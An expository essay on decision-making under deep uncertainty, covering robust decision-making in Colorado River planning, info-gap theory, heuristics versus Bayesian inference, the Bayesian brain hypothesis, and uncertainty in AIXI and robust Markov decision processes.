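Sunstein advises regulators to compare how large the outcomes are. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, while a ban would bring nothing. A government following maximin would ban the technology, but one that can easily bear the loss might reasonably allow it. Sunstein finds maximin most attractive when the worst outcomes differ greatly, the best outcomes are similar, and the precaution is not too expensive. He offers no rule for the hardest cases, but he would accept strong measures against a genuine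 catastrophe even if some of them proved unnecessary.

### Testing plans in many futures

Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision-making* around 2000. Planners propose several plans, simulate each one in a large number of possible futures, not just the worst case, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plans and repeat the process. Mogensen and Thorstad explain in *Tough enough?* (2020) that traditional scenario planning uses a handful of futures, sometimes just two or three.

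The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the large dams on the Colorado River, recently used the method to compare rules for the river's main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. The existing rules expire in 2026. Hydrologists expect the river to become drier but do not agree on how much or how fast. The Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why the agency did not simply calculate the risk of a shortage. The result would depend heavily on the river flows it assumed. If the assumed flows were too high, the analysis would hide dangers, and if they were too low, it would lead to unnecessary cuts in water deliveries.

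The agency compared five plans by simulating each one in 1,200 futures from January 2027 to December 2060. The futures combined 400 sequences of river flows with three starting levels for the reservoirs. In one test, a plan failed in a given future if Lake Powell fell below 3,500 feet above sea level in any month. That is ten feet above the lowest level at which the dam can generate power. A plan's *robustness* was the percentage of futures in which it did not fail.

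The agency then used an algorithm to find which feature of the river's flow best predicted failure. The algorithm tried 15 features, such as the driest single year and the driest ten years in a row. For each one, it looked for a cut-off at which about 90% of the futures it classed as safe really were safe. One plan ties releases from Lake Powell mainly to the average flow of the previous three years. Under this plan, the lake is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so a repeat of those years would probably make the plan fail.

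People who disagree about the future climate can all use this result. It depends partly on which futures the agency simulated, because the algorithm's 90% is a share of those futures, but it depends on that choice much less than a single risk figure would.

In its draft *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation concludes that several plans could balance deliveries against storage if conditions improve, but that even unprecedented cuts might not stabilize the reservoirs in critically dry futures. The bureau issued the final version in July 2026, and the executive summary repeats this warning.

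Outsiders helped revise the plans. The agency put a version of the analysis online, and by November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 plans of their own. The online tool helped shape two of the five plans in the draft. Some experts still thought the plans didn't cut deliveries enough in some scenarios and that the flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity, as Aspen Journalism reported in *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026).

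The choice of futures can also affect which plan looks best. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, another study of the Colorado, argues that analysts often treat uncertain factors as evenly spread and unrelated to one another. If the factors actually move together, a different policy may be the most robust.

### Plans that change course

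Planners can keep a plan that fails in some futures if they can see the failure coming. An *adaptive plan* specifies in advance what to monitor (the *signpost*) and the value at which to change course (the *trigger*). Under the Colorado plan that follows recent flows, cuts to deliveries from Lake Mead start when the lake falls to 1,145 feet and reach a maximum of 2.1 million acre-feet a year at 1,000 feet. In a 2012 study of the same river, a simulated manager checked the levels of both lakes and the flow of the previous five years. When these measures fell below preset values, the manager began the next project on a list that included water recycling and desalination.

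Suppose a town can build a high sea wall for $100 million, or a low one for $60 million that it can later raise for another $50 million. If the sea rises slowly, the low wall is enough, and a high wall would waste $40 million. If the sea rises fast, starting with the low wall costs $110 million, $10 million more than building the high wall at once. Starting low therefore limits the town's greatest regret to $10 million, and the town doesn't need to estimate how likely a fast rise is.

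The trigger has to leave enough time to act. If raising the wall takes ten years and the sea rises by a centimetre a year, the town must start work by the time the water is ten centimetres below the danger level. If the rise then speeds up to three centimetres a year, the water will reach that level in less than four years. An earlier trigger would be safer, but the town would waste money if the sea stopped rising. Planners still have to judge how fast conditions might change, and they can only choose signals for changes they have thought of.

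### Info-gap robustness

RAND lists *info-gap theory* among the methods related to robust decision-making. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed it for cases where an agent has an estimate but doesn't know how wrong it might be. An act's robustness is the largest error in the estimate at which the act is still sure to meet its target. If $\tilde{x}$ is the estimate, $t$ the target and $h$ the error as a proportion of the estimate, then

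$$\hat{h}(a) = \max\{h : u(a,x) \geq t \text{ for every } x \text{ with } |x - \tilde{x}| \leq h\tilde{x}\}$$

Suppose a water company estimates a river's flow at 100 units. If the flow is $x$, a large treatment works has a utility of $2x - 120$ and a small one has a utility of $x - 30$. At the estimated flow, the large works is better, by 80 to 70. But if the company's target is a utility of 50, the large works needs a flow of at least 85 and the small one only needs 80. The flow can be 20% below the estimate with the small works, compared with 15% with the large one, so the company should build the small one. With a target of 65, the flow can be 7.5% below the estimate with the large works and only 5% with the small one, so the company should build the large one.

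The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method searches only around an estimate that may be poor. Suppose the company could instead import water whenever the flow falls below 88, and would then meet the target of 50 at every flow except those between 88 and 92. This option has a robustness of only 8%, so it ranks below the small works, even though the small works fails at every flow below 80. If the true flow is 60, a company that followed the ranking would miss a target it could have met by importing water.

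Defenders of the theory reply that $h$ has no upper limit, so the search can extend as far from the estimate as necessary. But the search stops where the act first misses its target, and does not cover anything beyond that point. This matters little if the estimate is likely to be nearly right, but an agent who says so is judging how probable large errors are, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

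### Whether robust satisficing avoids probabilities

Info-gap theory and robust decision-making both recommend *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the act that stays good enough over the widest range of possibilities. Mogensen and Thorstad examine it as a standard of rational choice rather than a rule of thumb, because a rule of thumb needs evidence that it works, and plans for the distant future are too recent to have a record of success.

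The main argument for robust satisficing is that a policy that is best according to somebody's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Mogensen and Thorstad think a similar complaint applies to most rules for credal sets. E-admissibility can permit an act because a single probability function favors it, no matter how many others count against it, and maxmin evaluates each act only by the most pessimistic function for that act. Robust satisficing takes account of how much of the credal set supports an act.

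To measure how much of the range that is, an agent has to give the possibilities weights. If there are $N$ futures, and $g(a,s)$ is 1 when plan $a$ meets its target in future $s$ and 0 when it doesn't, the plan's score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_s g(a,s)$$

This is also the plan's expected utility if every future has a probability of $1/N$, success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that three operations researchers noted this equivalence in 1972.

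The Bureau of Reclamation's ranking depends on the mix of futures just as it would if its percentages were likelihoods, although the bureau does not treat them that way. Suppose one plan succeeds in 700 of 1,200 futures and another in 600. If analysts add 300 very dry futures in which only the second plan succeeds, the first plan's score falls to 47% and the second's rises to 60%. Mogensen and Thorstad's example is a study from 2000 that compared a carbon tax with a mixture of tax and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures. It found the mixture better when it was at least moderately probable both that climate change would cause high damage and that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. One can read these probabilities as shares of a set of equally weighted futures.

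Mogensen and Thorstad offer a defence of the version of robust satisficing that counts probability functions instead of futures. On Joyce's view, no single probability function in a credal set is the correct one. A measure of how much of the set supports an act is therefore not the chance that anything is true, so it isn't a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this is, partly because planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one function is correct. The defence doesn't work for futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

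They also ask why an act should only have to be good enough. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon recommended ending a search at the first satisfactory option, because searching further takes time and effort. That reason doesn't apply when all the options are already known. An agent who may choose any sufficiently robust policy might choose one that does worse than another policy in every future. A separate rule excluding such policies would prevent this.

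A better argument for satisficing treats each probability function in the credal set as a voter. Under a rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966, each function votes for the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose a mixture of tax and subsidies beats a tax alone by 60% to 40%. If the mixture is then offered in two versions that each get 30% of the votes, the tax wins. Under satisficing, each function votes for every acceptable policy, so those that support one version of the mixture can usually support the other too, and the tax gains nothing from the split.

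This works only if a policy's acceptability doesn't depend on which other policies are available. RAND's researchers usually define acceptability by regret, so a new option can change which of the old ones are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, such as the 3,500 feet in the Colorado study. But under a fixed threshold, a plan that lets the lake fall to 3,499 feet for a month is as unacceptable as one that empties it. Mogensen and Thorstad think the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing is that some voting methods use no threshold.

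A score that counts futures is therefore a rough kind of expected utility, whose weights depend on how the analysts chose the futures. Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails is a more genuine alternative. Planners can learn that ten years below 11.9 million acre-feet would make a plan fail, without having to estimate how likely such a drought is. They still need some idea of its likelihood to decide whether to reject the plan, which is presumably why the Bureau of Reclamation compared the figure with the record.

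### Why ignoring information can help

Some rules are simple enough to apply in seconds. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that these rules are quicker than complicated methods and often more accurate, especially in large worlds.

Statisticians can explain how this is possible by dividing the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

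*Bias* is the difference between the truth and the average prediction a method would make over many samples of data. *Variance* measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. *Noise* is variation in the quantity being predicted, which no method can remove.

Suppose a farmer wants to predict next year's harvest from one field and has four years of records. The harvest varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 30 sacks, so the noise variance is 30², or 900. The district average is 100 sacks, and her field's true average, which she doesn't know, is 110. She can predict either the average of her four records or the district average.

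| Prediction | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of her records | 0 | 225 | 900 | 1,125 |
| District average | 100 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |

She does better by ignoring her own records, because four years are too few to show reliably how her field differs from the others. With more than nine years of data, the variance would fall below 100, and she would do better to use her records.

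The same trade-off affects investors. The standard theory of investment, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, finds the best balance between a portfolio's expected return and its risk. To apply it to 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances, while dividing the money equally requires no estimates. In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal division with 14 optimizing methods on seven sets of data. None of the 14 consistently beat equal division on returns that it had not used for its estimates. The economists calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50, but analysts usually work with 60 or 120 months.

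Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that optimization had done badly because it relied on expected returns estimated from short samples. With longer samples or simple, sensible assumptions about returns, they found that optimized portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones. So the first study is good evidence against relying on a few years of returns, but weaker evidence against optimization in general.

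Gigerenzer's group has mostly studied rules for comparing two things. A person using *take-the-best* checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first clue that distinguishes the two. To judge which of two German cities is larger, for example, she might first ask whether either is the national capital. If neither is, she asks whether only one has a team in the top football league. If so, she picks that city and ignores everything else.

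In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule on 20 data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates and professors' salaries. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tested its predictions on the other half. Multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, fitted the first half better, with 77% of comparisons correct against 75% for take-the-best. On the new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

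Ordinary regression is a weak benchmark when data are scarce, because it does nothing to limit variance. The training and test cases also came from the same datasets. These results therefore suggest that simple rules work well with small samples, but not that they work well when the world changes unexpectedly.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian farmer would not have to choose between her records and the district average. Suppose she knows that the true averages of fields in the district have a standard deviation of 10 sacks around 100. With bell-shaped distributions, her best prediction gives her own records a weight of

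$$w = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 900/4} \approx 0.31$$

and gives the district average the other 0.69. For a field whose true average is 110, the total error is about 969, which is lower than for either simple method. If she were certain that all fields had the same average, her prior would have a standard deviation of 0 and $w$ would be 0. Ignoring her records is therefore what a Bayesian with an infinitely strong prior would do.

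In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best, and a rule that counts the clues on each side, can also be derived as limits of Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors. In their tests, priors of intermediate strength did best. On this account, simple rules succeed because their assumptions are roughly right, but an agent can do better by giving a small weight to the information these rules ignore.

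This convincingly explains why simple rules work, but the farmer needed to know how much fields differ before she could calculate $w$. Whether a simple rule suits her problem also depends on how much fields differ, even if, as Gigerenzer's supporters can say, she doesn't need that estimate to apply the rule. If fields differed by 50 sacks, ignoring her own records would be a serious mistake.

### The cost of calculation

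Even an agent with a suitable prior may be unable to use it. Thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion combinations of answers. The agent can avoid storing a credence for each combination if each answer depends directly on only a few others. If each depends on at most two, the agent needs at most 30 × 4 = 120 numbers. But working out the probability of one answer from evidence about the others may still require adding up the probabilities of a vast number of combinations.

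In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is *NP-hard*, which means, roughly, that no method can be fast on every network unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. Inference is still easy on many networks, such as those whose connections never form a loop. An agent with limited time therefore needs approximations that work well on the problems it meets.

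One common approximation is to draw a few possibilities at random, in proportion to their probability, and act on the majority. Suppose an agent must choose between two answers, and the probability that the first is correct is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that calculated this probability exactly would choose correctly 75% of the time on average. An agent that drew one sample would do so 66.7% of the time, rising to 70% with three samples and 71.4% with five, so most of the benefit comes from the first sample.

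*Resource-rational analysis*, a research programme associated with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, asks which method of thinking is worth its cost. The best method $m$ maximizes

$$E[\text{utility of the choice that } m \text{ produces}] - \text{cost}(m)$$

If a correct answer earns 100 points and each sample subtracts 2, the agent averages 64.7 points with one sample, 64.0 with three and 61.4 with five, so it should stop after one. If each sample subtracts only 1 point, it should take three.

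Finding the best method can be harder than solving the original problem. Supporters reply that evolution, learning or a designer may already have found it for the agent, which is plausible for problems that recur often. But the formula also contains an expected value, and the calculation above assumed that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. An agent that doesn't know what kinds of problem it will face has no well-founded average to maximize. A prior over kinds of problem may still be easier to justify than a prior over every state of the world, because an agent can learn from experience which kinds it meets most often.

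## Whether brains reason in probabilities

An agent with little time can get most of the benefit of a probability calculation from a few random samples. Many neuroscientists think that brains do something like this, or even carry out the whole calculation. According to the *Bayesian brain hypothesis*, which goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, the brain uses Bayes' rule to combine noisy signals from the senses with prior expectations. The name covers three different claims:

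- *Behaviour:* people respond much as Bayes' rule prescribes.
- *Representation:* something in the brain reflects how uncertain a signal is.
- *Computation:* the brain works out its conclusions from probability distributions.

Behaving as if one reasons in probabilities does not show that the brain calculates them, though people often take evidence for the first as evidence for the second. Someone who follows a barometer because her grandmother did may behave exactly like a Bayesian without having a prior. A driver who slows down whenever the windscreen fogs up is responding to uncertainty, but he need not be calculating probabilities.

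### Combining sight and touch

Suppose you look at a block while holding it. It seems 10 cm tall by sight and 13 cm by touch, and the errors of the two senses have standard deviations of 1 cm and 2 cm. If the errors are unbiased, independent and bell-shaped, and no height was more probable beforehand, Bayes' rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

$$w_{\text{sight}} = \frac{1/1^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = 0.8$$

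$$\text{estimate} = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 13 = 10.6$$

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1^2 \times 2^2}{1^2 + 2^2} = 0.8$$

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.89, so it is more reliable than either sense alone. A plain average would have a standard deviation of 1.12, which is worse than sight alone. The farmer who combined her own records with the district average used the same kind of weighting.

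Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people weight their senses this way. Four observers judged which of two ridges, each about 55 mm high, was taller. They saw a three-dimensional image of each ridge in a mirror and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. The researchers first tested each sense separately. By touch, observers could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height. By sight, they could detect a difference of 4% when the image was clear, but it had to be 20% when the image was noisiest.

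From these figures, the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest one. Ernst and Banks then let observers use both senses, and made the seen and felt heights of one ridge differ by up to 6 mm. The observers' weights and the smallest difference they could detect were both close to the predictions. No observer noticed that the seen and felt heights sometimes differed.

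The noise in the image changed at random from trial to trial, and nobody told the observers whether they were right, so they must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge appeared. This is good evidence that something in the brain reflects how reliable a sense is at that moment. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* (2014) finds that the weights also adjust when a tool changes how sensitive touch is. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) report optimal weighting within touch itself, when people judge a disk's size from the distance between their fingers and how its edge presses into the skin.

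The experiment provides less support for the claim about computation. Ernst and Banks point out that neurons could produce the same result without calculating any variances. Suppose each neuron responds most strongly to one height and less strongly to similar heights. A clear image then produces a narrow peak of activity across the visual neurons, and a noisy image produces a broad one. Multiplying this activity by that of the touch neurons, height by height, gives a combined peak closer to the narrower of the two. One could still say that these neurons compute with distributions, so the claim is hard to test until its supporters specify what would count as doing so.

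### Where perception falls short

Other experiments have been less favourable to the hypothesis. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, review eight classes of perceptual judgement in which people depart from the ideal. In some studies of combined senses, people relied on sight more than its accuracy justified, and in others they did no better with two sources of information than with one. Children don't combine their senses optimally until they are about ten. Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, had people enclose objects on a screen with cursors they moved by hand. The effects were in the predicted direction, but their sizes differed systematically from the formula's predictions.

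Averages can also hide the biases of individuals. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Groups in such experiments usually look almost unbiased on average, but in 57 of the 68 sessions the person significantly favoured one of the two answers. When one answer is correct more often than the other, people usually adjust for this too little. They also tend to be overconfident in hard tasks and underconfident in easy ones.

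Rahnev and Denison caution against general claims that people are either optimal or suboptimal. Whether a response is optimal depends on what one assumes about the noise in the senses, the person's prior, the costs of errors and the decision rule. For example, someone who reduces her winnings by spending too long on each question may care more about being right than about the money. Even a clear failure can have different causes. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) notes that many earlier studies could not distinguish people who used the wrong strategy from people who used the right one imprecisely.

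Some results support the claim about representation but not the one about computation. In some studies that Rahnev and Denison review, most people's confidence depended on how uncertain the signal was, but a simple rule described their confidence better than the probability of being right did. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports a 2025 experiment in which autistic and non-autistic people both took uncertainty into account, and both groups departed further from the ideal when the image was faint.

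Tasks with only two possible answers reveal little about whether the brain uses whole distributions, because a single number is enough to describe the probabilities of both. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more than two alternatives. Their models suggest that most of the information in the sensory signal is lost before the brain makes a decision. If so, the decision can't depend on a full distribution over the alternatives.

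### Carrying probabilities over to new conditions

Someone can learn by trial and error how to respond in each situation, and so match Bayes' rule without using it. To test for this, the vision scientists Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed changing the task after people have learned it. Someone who has learned a prior can combine it with new evidence at once, whereas someone who has only learned responses will have to start again.

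In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) asked people to use five dots, representing splashes, to guess where a coin had landed in a pond. The best guess lies between the thrower's usual target and the centre of the splashes, and it should be closer to the splashes when the thrower is inaccurate or the splashes are close together. Some participants trained with an accurate thrower whose splashes were close together and an inaccurate one whose splashes were scattered. They then faced the inaccurate thrower with splashes close together, and no longer saw where the coin had landed.

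Participants adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. A score of 1 meant that a participant adjusted as much as a Bayesian with the same estimates of the uncertainties would, and 0 meant no adjustment. For example, if a participant's weight on the splashes should have risen from 0.4 to 0.8, a score of 0.5 meant it rose to 0.6. The average was 0.59 for people who had learned about the two throwers one after the other and 0.46 for those who had learned about both at once, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

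In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues showed participants splashes with a spread they had not seen while learning about the thrower. They did better when the new spread lay between two familiar ones than when it lay outside the familiar range, but fell short of the ideal in both cases. A second set of data confirmed the results of both experiments.

These scores are higher than memorization alone would produce, but lower than accurate use of Bayes' rule would. Participants may have learned a smooth rule linking the spread of the splashes to a response, since such a rule would work worst outside the range in which they learned it. Earlier studies found better transfer when people could rely on a lifetime's experience, or when the experimenters displayed the prior on the screen. People's judgements therefore seem most Bayesian in familiar conditions, or when someone else has partly set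 up the small world for them.

### Capacity, time and energy

Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, argues that brains are unlikely to be able to do the calculations Bayesian inference requires. A full distribution over a complicated scene covers too many combinations for a brain to represent, and exact inference would take too long. Bayesian models also usually update one step at a time, while neurons work in parallel and at several speeds. Finally, brains have limited energy, and Mangalam thinks evolution favours methods that are fast, robust and energy-efficient over those that are statistically best.

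These are good objections to exact inference about complicated scenes, but they barely apply to combining two height estimates, which takes only a few multiplications.

Mangalam adds that brain activity has more extreme fluctuations than a bell curve allows, although many Bayesian models assume bell curves. This is a problem for the inverse-variance formula, but Bayes' rule works with other distributions too. If large errors are common, a wide disagreement between two senses is a reason to distrust one of them, and people do tend to discount one sense when this happens.

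Defenders of the hypothesis usually reply that the brain approximates probabilistic reasoning. According to theories of *neural sampling*, the activity of a group of neurons represents one possibility at a time, and represents more probable possibilities more often. The brain then wouldn't have to store a whole distribution, and the seemingly random variation in neural activity would be part of the calculation.

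Sampling makes estimates noisier. If the brain averaged four independent samples of the block's height, the variance of the combined estimate would rise by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1. But the variances for sight alone and touch alone would also rise by a quarter, to 1.25 and 5, and the formula would still predict the combined result:

$$\frac{1.25 \times 5}{1.25 + 5} = 1$$

Ernst and Banks's test would therefore have come out the same whether the brain calculated exactly or took a fixed number of samples. Mangalam answers that talk of approximation is too vague until someone identifies the circuits that do it. This is a fair demand of anyone who claims that the brain samples, but not of someone who claims only that people's behaviour is close to Bayesian.

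### Whether Bayesian models can fit anything

A Bayesian who is free to choose the prior can explain almost any result. Suppose one of two images appears on 75% of trials, but a participant responds as if it appeared on 60%. A critic will say that she neglects the base rate. A Bayesian can say that she started out expecting the images to be equally common and has not yet seen enough trials to fully abandon that expectation.

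Rahnev and Denison connect this problem to Wald's complete class theorem, and write that any decision rule is optimal under some prior. This is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only admissible rules, but a modeller still has plenty of freedom.

The problem arises in explanations of visual illusions. For example, faint objects seem to move more slowly than they do. Bayesians attribute this to a prior for slow motion, which makes sense because most things around us are still or move slowly. Mangalam objects that researchers typically infer such priors from the very illusions they want to explain. Later experiments have also challenged the slow-motion explanation.

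A modeller can also choose what goal to attribute to the brain. In *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) imagine two neurons that each carry information about the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options. One always narrows the options to two, which provides 1 bit of information but leaves a 50% chance of choosing the wrong answer. The other provides only 0.96 bits but indicates the right answer 80% of the time, so it is more useful for answering the question even though it transmits less information. Park and Pillow also reanalysed a classic recording from a cell in a blowfly's eye, which biologists had interpreted for forty years as evidence that the cell transmits as much information as possible. They found that the cell's responses were more consistent with minimising a measure of error that gives relatively little extra weight to large errors.

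Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring each part of the model separately and then predicting something new. In their experiment on sight and touch, Ernst and Banks assumed a flat prior and predicted the combined results from tests of each sense alone, so Mangalam seems wrong to include the experiment among his examples of models fitted after the fact.

Mangalam's criticism is stronger where defenders change the theory after a failed prediction. In one case, recordings from single neurons in macaques did not show an effect that a Bayesian theory of perception had predicted. Supporters suggested that the relevant processes might operate on a different scale, or that the effect might appear only in certain tasks. Either could be true, but each explanation would need a separate test. Mangalam also argues that the hypothesis can't be refuted and that many findings contradict it, but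 these claims can't both be true of the same version of the hypothesis. The broad version may be too flexible to test, while many specific models have made testable predictions, some of which have failed.

### Brain activity when the odds are unknown

People often avoid unknown odds, and some researchers have looked for a separate brain mechanism that might explain this. In *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015) scanned people while they bet on which of three types of card someone would draw from a deck of 100. Participants could take $3 for certain or try to win $10 by guessing correctly. They always knew the number of cards of one type. In risky trials, the other two types were equally common. In ambiguous trials, participants knew only the combined number of those two types. In conflict trials, they received two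 incompatible counts of them, such as two of one type and four of the other in the first count, and the reverse in the second.

In the analysed brain scans of 32 people, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, varied with the amount of ambiguity and with how strongly a person avoided it. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper region that helps value rewards, varied in the same way with conflict. People avoided conflict more than ambiguity, and those who disliked one did not especially dislike the other.

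Maxmin predicts the opposite preference if participants took the information at face value, because when six cards are ambiguous there may be none of the type a participant bets on, whereas both of the conflicting counts include at least two. Missing information and disagreement therefore seem to affect people differently, even though theories of credal sets can represent both as a range of probabilities.

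The evidence that ambiguity and risk involve different mechanisms is weaker. *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* (2024) pools the results of many imaging studies. It finds that choices under ambiguity and under risk both produce peaks of activity in the paracingulate gyrus, near the midline at the front of the brain, and in the right middle frontal gyrus. The peaks for the two kinds of choice are only 4 mm apart in the first region and less than 8 mm apart in the second. Activity in the thalamus appears only for ambiguity, but it may have narrowly missed the threshold for risk. *Information about others' choices selectively alters risk tolerance* (2021) also describes risk and ambiguity as engaging the same broad sets of regions, although people's attitudes to the two are only weakly related.

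Studies don't always mean the same thing by ambiguity. *Adolescents’ risky decision-making activates neural networks related to social cognition* (2014) uses the word for choices whose odds are unknown or close to even. Its example is guessing which side of a house a car will appear on when both sides are equally likely, which Ellsberg would have called risk. It also cites an earlier analysis that linked ambiguous choices to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but such a link is hard to interpret if some of the odds were effectively known.

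The imaging studies therefore do not establish a separate mechanism for ambiguity. The same regions might be more active when the odds are unknown because the choice is more difficult or more worrying. Even activity that rises with the number of unknown cards would not rule out a Bayesian brain. If the brain gave a probability to each possible deck, it would spread those probabilities over more decks as the number of unknown cards grew. The activity might reflect that spread.

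## Artificial agents built for incomplete models

The best-known theoretical model of an ideal Bayesian agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI acts and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing those responses, and its prior favours short ones. If $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for an environment $\nu$, the value of a policy $\pi$ (a plan for what to do after every possible history) is

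$$V(\pi) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu(\pi)$$

where $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. An environment whose program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

Even AIXI's list of hypotheses is incomplete. It contains every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis on the list exactly describes a world with AIXI in it. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in an interview on the podcast AXRP, explains that less powerful agents have the same problem. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them, and none can fully describe it. A complete model of the agent would also predict its next action, and the agent might respond by doing the opposite. Realizability, the assumption that the truth is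 among the hypotheses, therefore fails for any agent that is part of the world it models.

### Missing probability

Some of the programs on AIXI's list stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them. One such program might give a history a probability of 0.5 and its possible continuations a total of only 0.4, leaving 0.1 missing. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes interpreting it as ignorance about what happens next. The program then represents a credal set, which contains a probability distribution for every way of dividing the missing 0.1 among the continuations.

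They value acts with the *Choquet integral*, which adds up utility in layers and multiplies each layer by the probability of reaching it. For utilities that are never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \geq b)\,db$$

Suppose a hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.5 to a utility of 10 and 0.3 to a utility of 4, leaves the other 0.2 unassigned, and the worst possible utility is 1. The agent is sure of the first unit of utility, has a 0.8 probability of the next three and a 0.5 probability of the last six, so the Choquet integral is 1 + 2.4 + 3 = 6.4. This is also the expected utility if the missing 0.2 goes to the worst outcome. For hypotheses of this kind, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set, so the agent follows maxmin.

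The two readings can lead to different choices. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, but after a choice of 2 the program stops half the time, before the reward arrives. With rewards weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at each step from then on, including the step where the program stopped, so always choosing 2 is worth 4/3.

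When rewards are never negative and can be 0, reading missing probability as death or as ignorance gives the same result, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros. The readings differ again when all rewards are negative. An agent that reads missing probability as death may then seek death to escape those rewards, while one that reads it as ignorance expects the worst rewards to continue.

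Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Reading it as ignorance also makes a policy's value easier to approximate in some cases. But they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and that one could instead ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the rest. Their hypotheses also cannot leave one part of the world open while making firm predictions about another, because missing probability could belong to any continuation.

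### Robust Markov decision processes

An agent may know how its world is organized without knowing the exact probabilities. A *Markov decision process* describes the world as a set of states. The current state and the agent's act determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for an agent that knows only a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities for each state $s$ and act $a$. The value of a state then satisfies

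$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \right]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary *Bellman equation*. The agent can solve it by starting with any values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until they settle.

Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. At full speed it earns 20 a day, and the chance that it will be broken the next day is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. At half speed it earns 15 and never breaks. A broken machine earns nothing for a day and then works again. The solution gives the working state a value of 150 and the broken state a value of 135:

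$$\text{half speed: } 15 + 0.9 \times 150 = 150$$

$$\text{full speed: } 20 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 150 + 0.5 \times 135) = 148.25$$

The robust agent therefore runs the machine at half speed. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.3, would run it at full speed and expect about 157.

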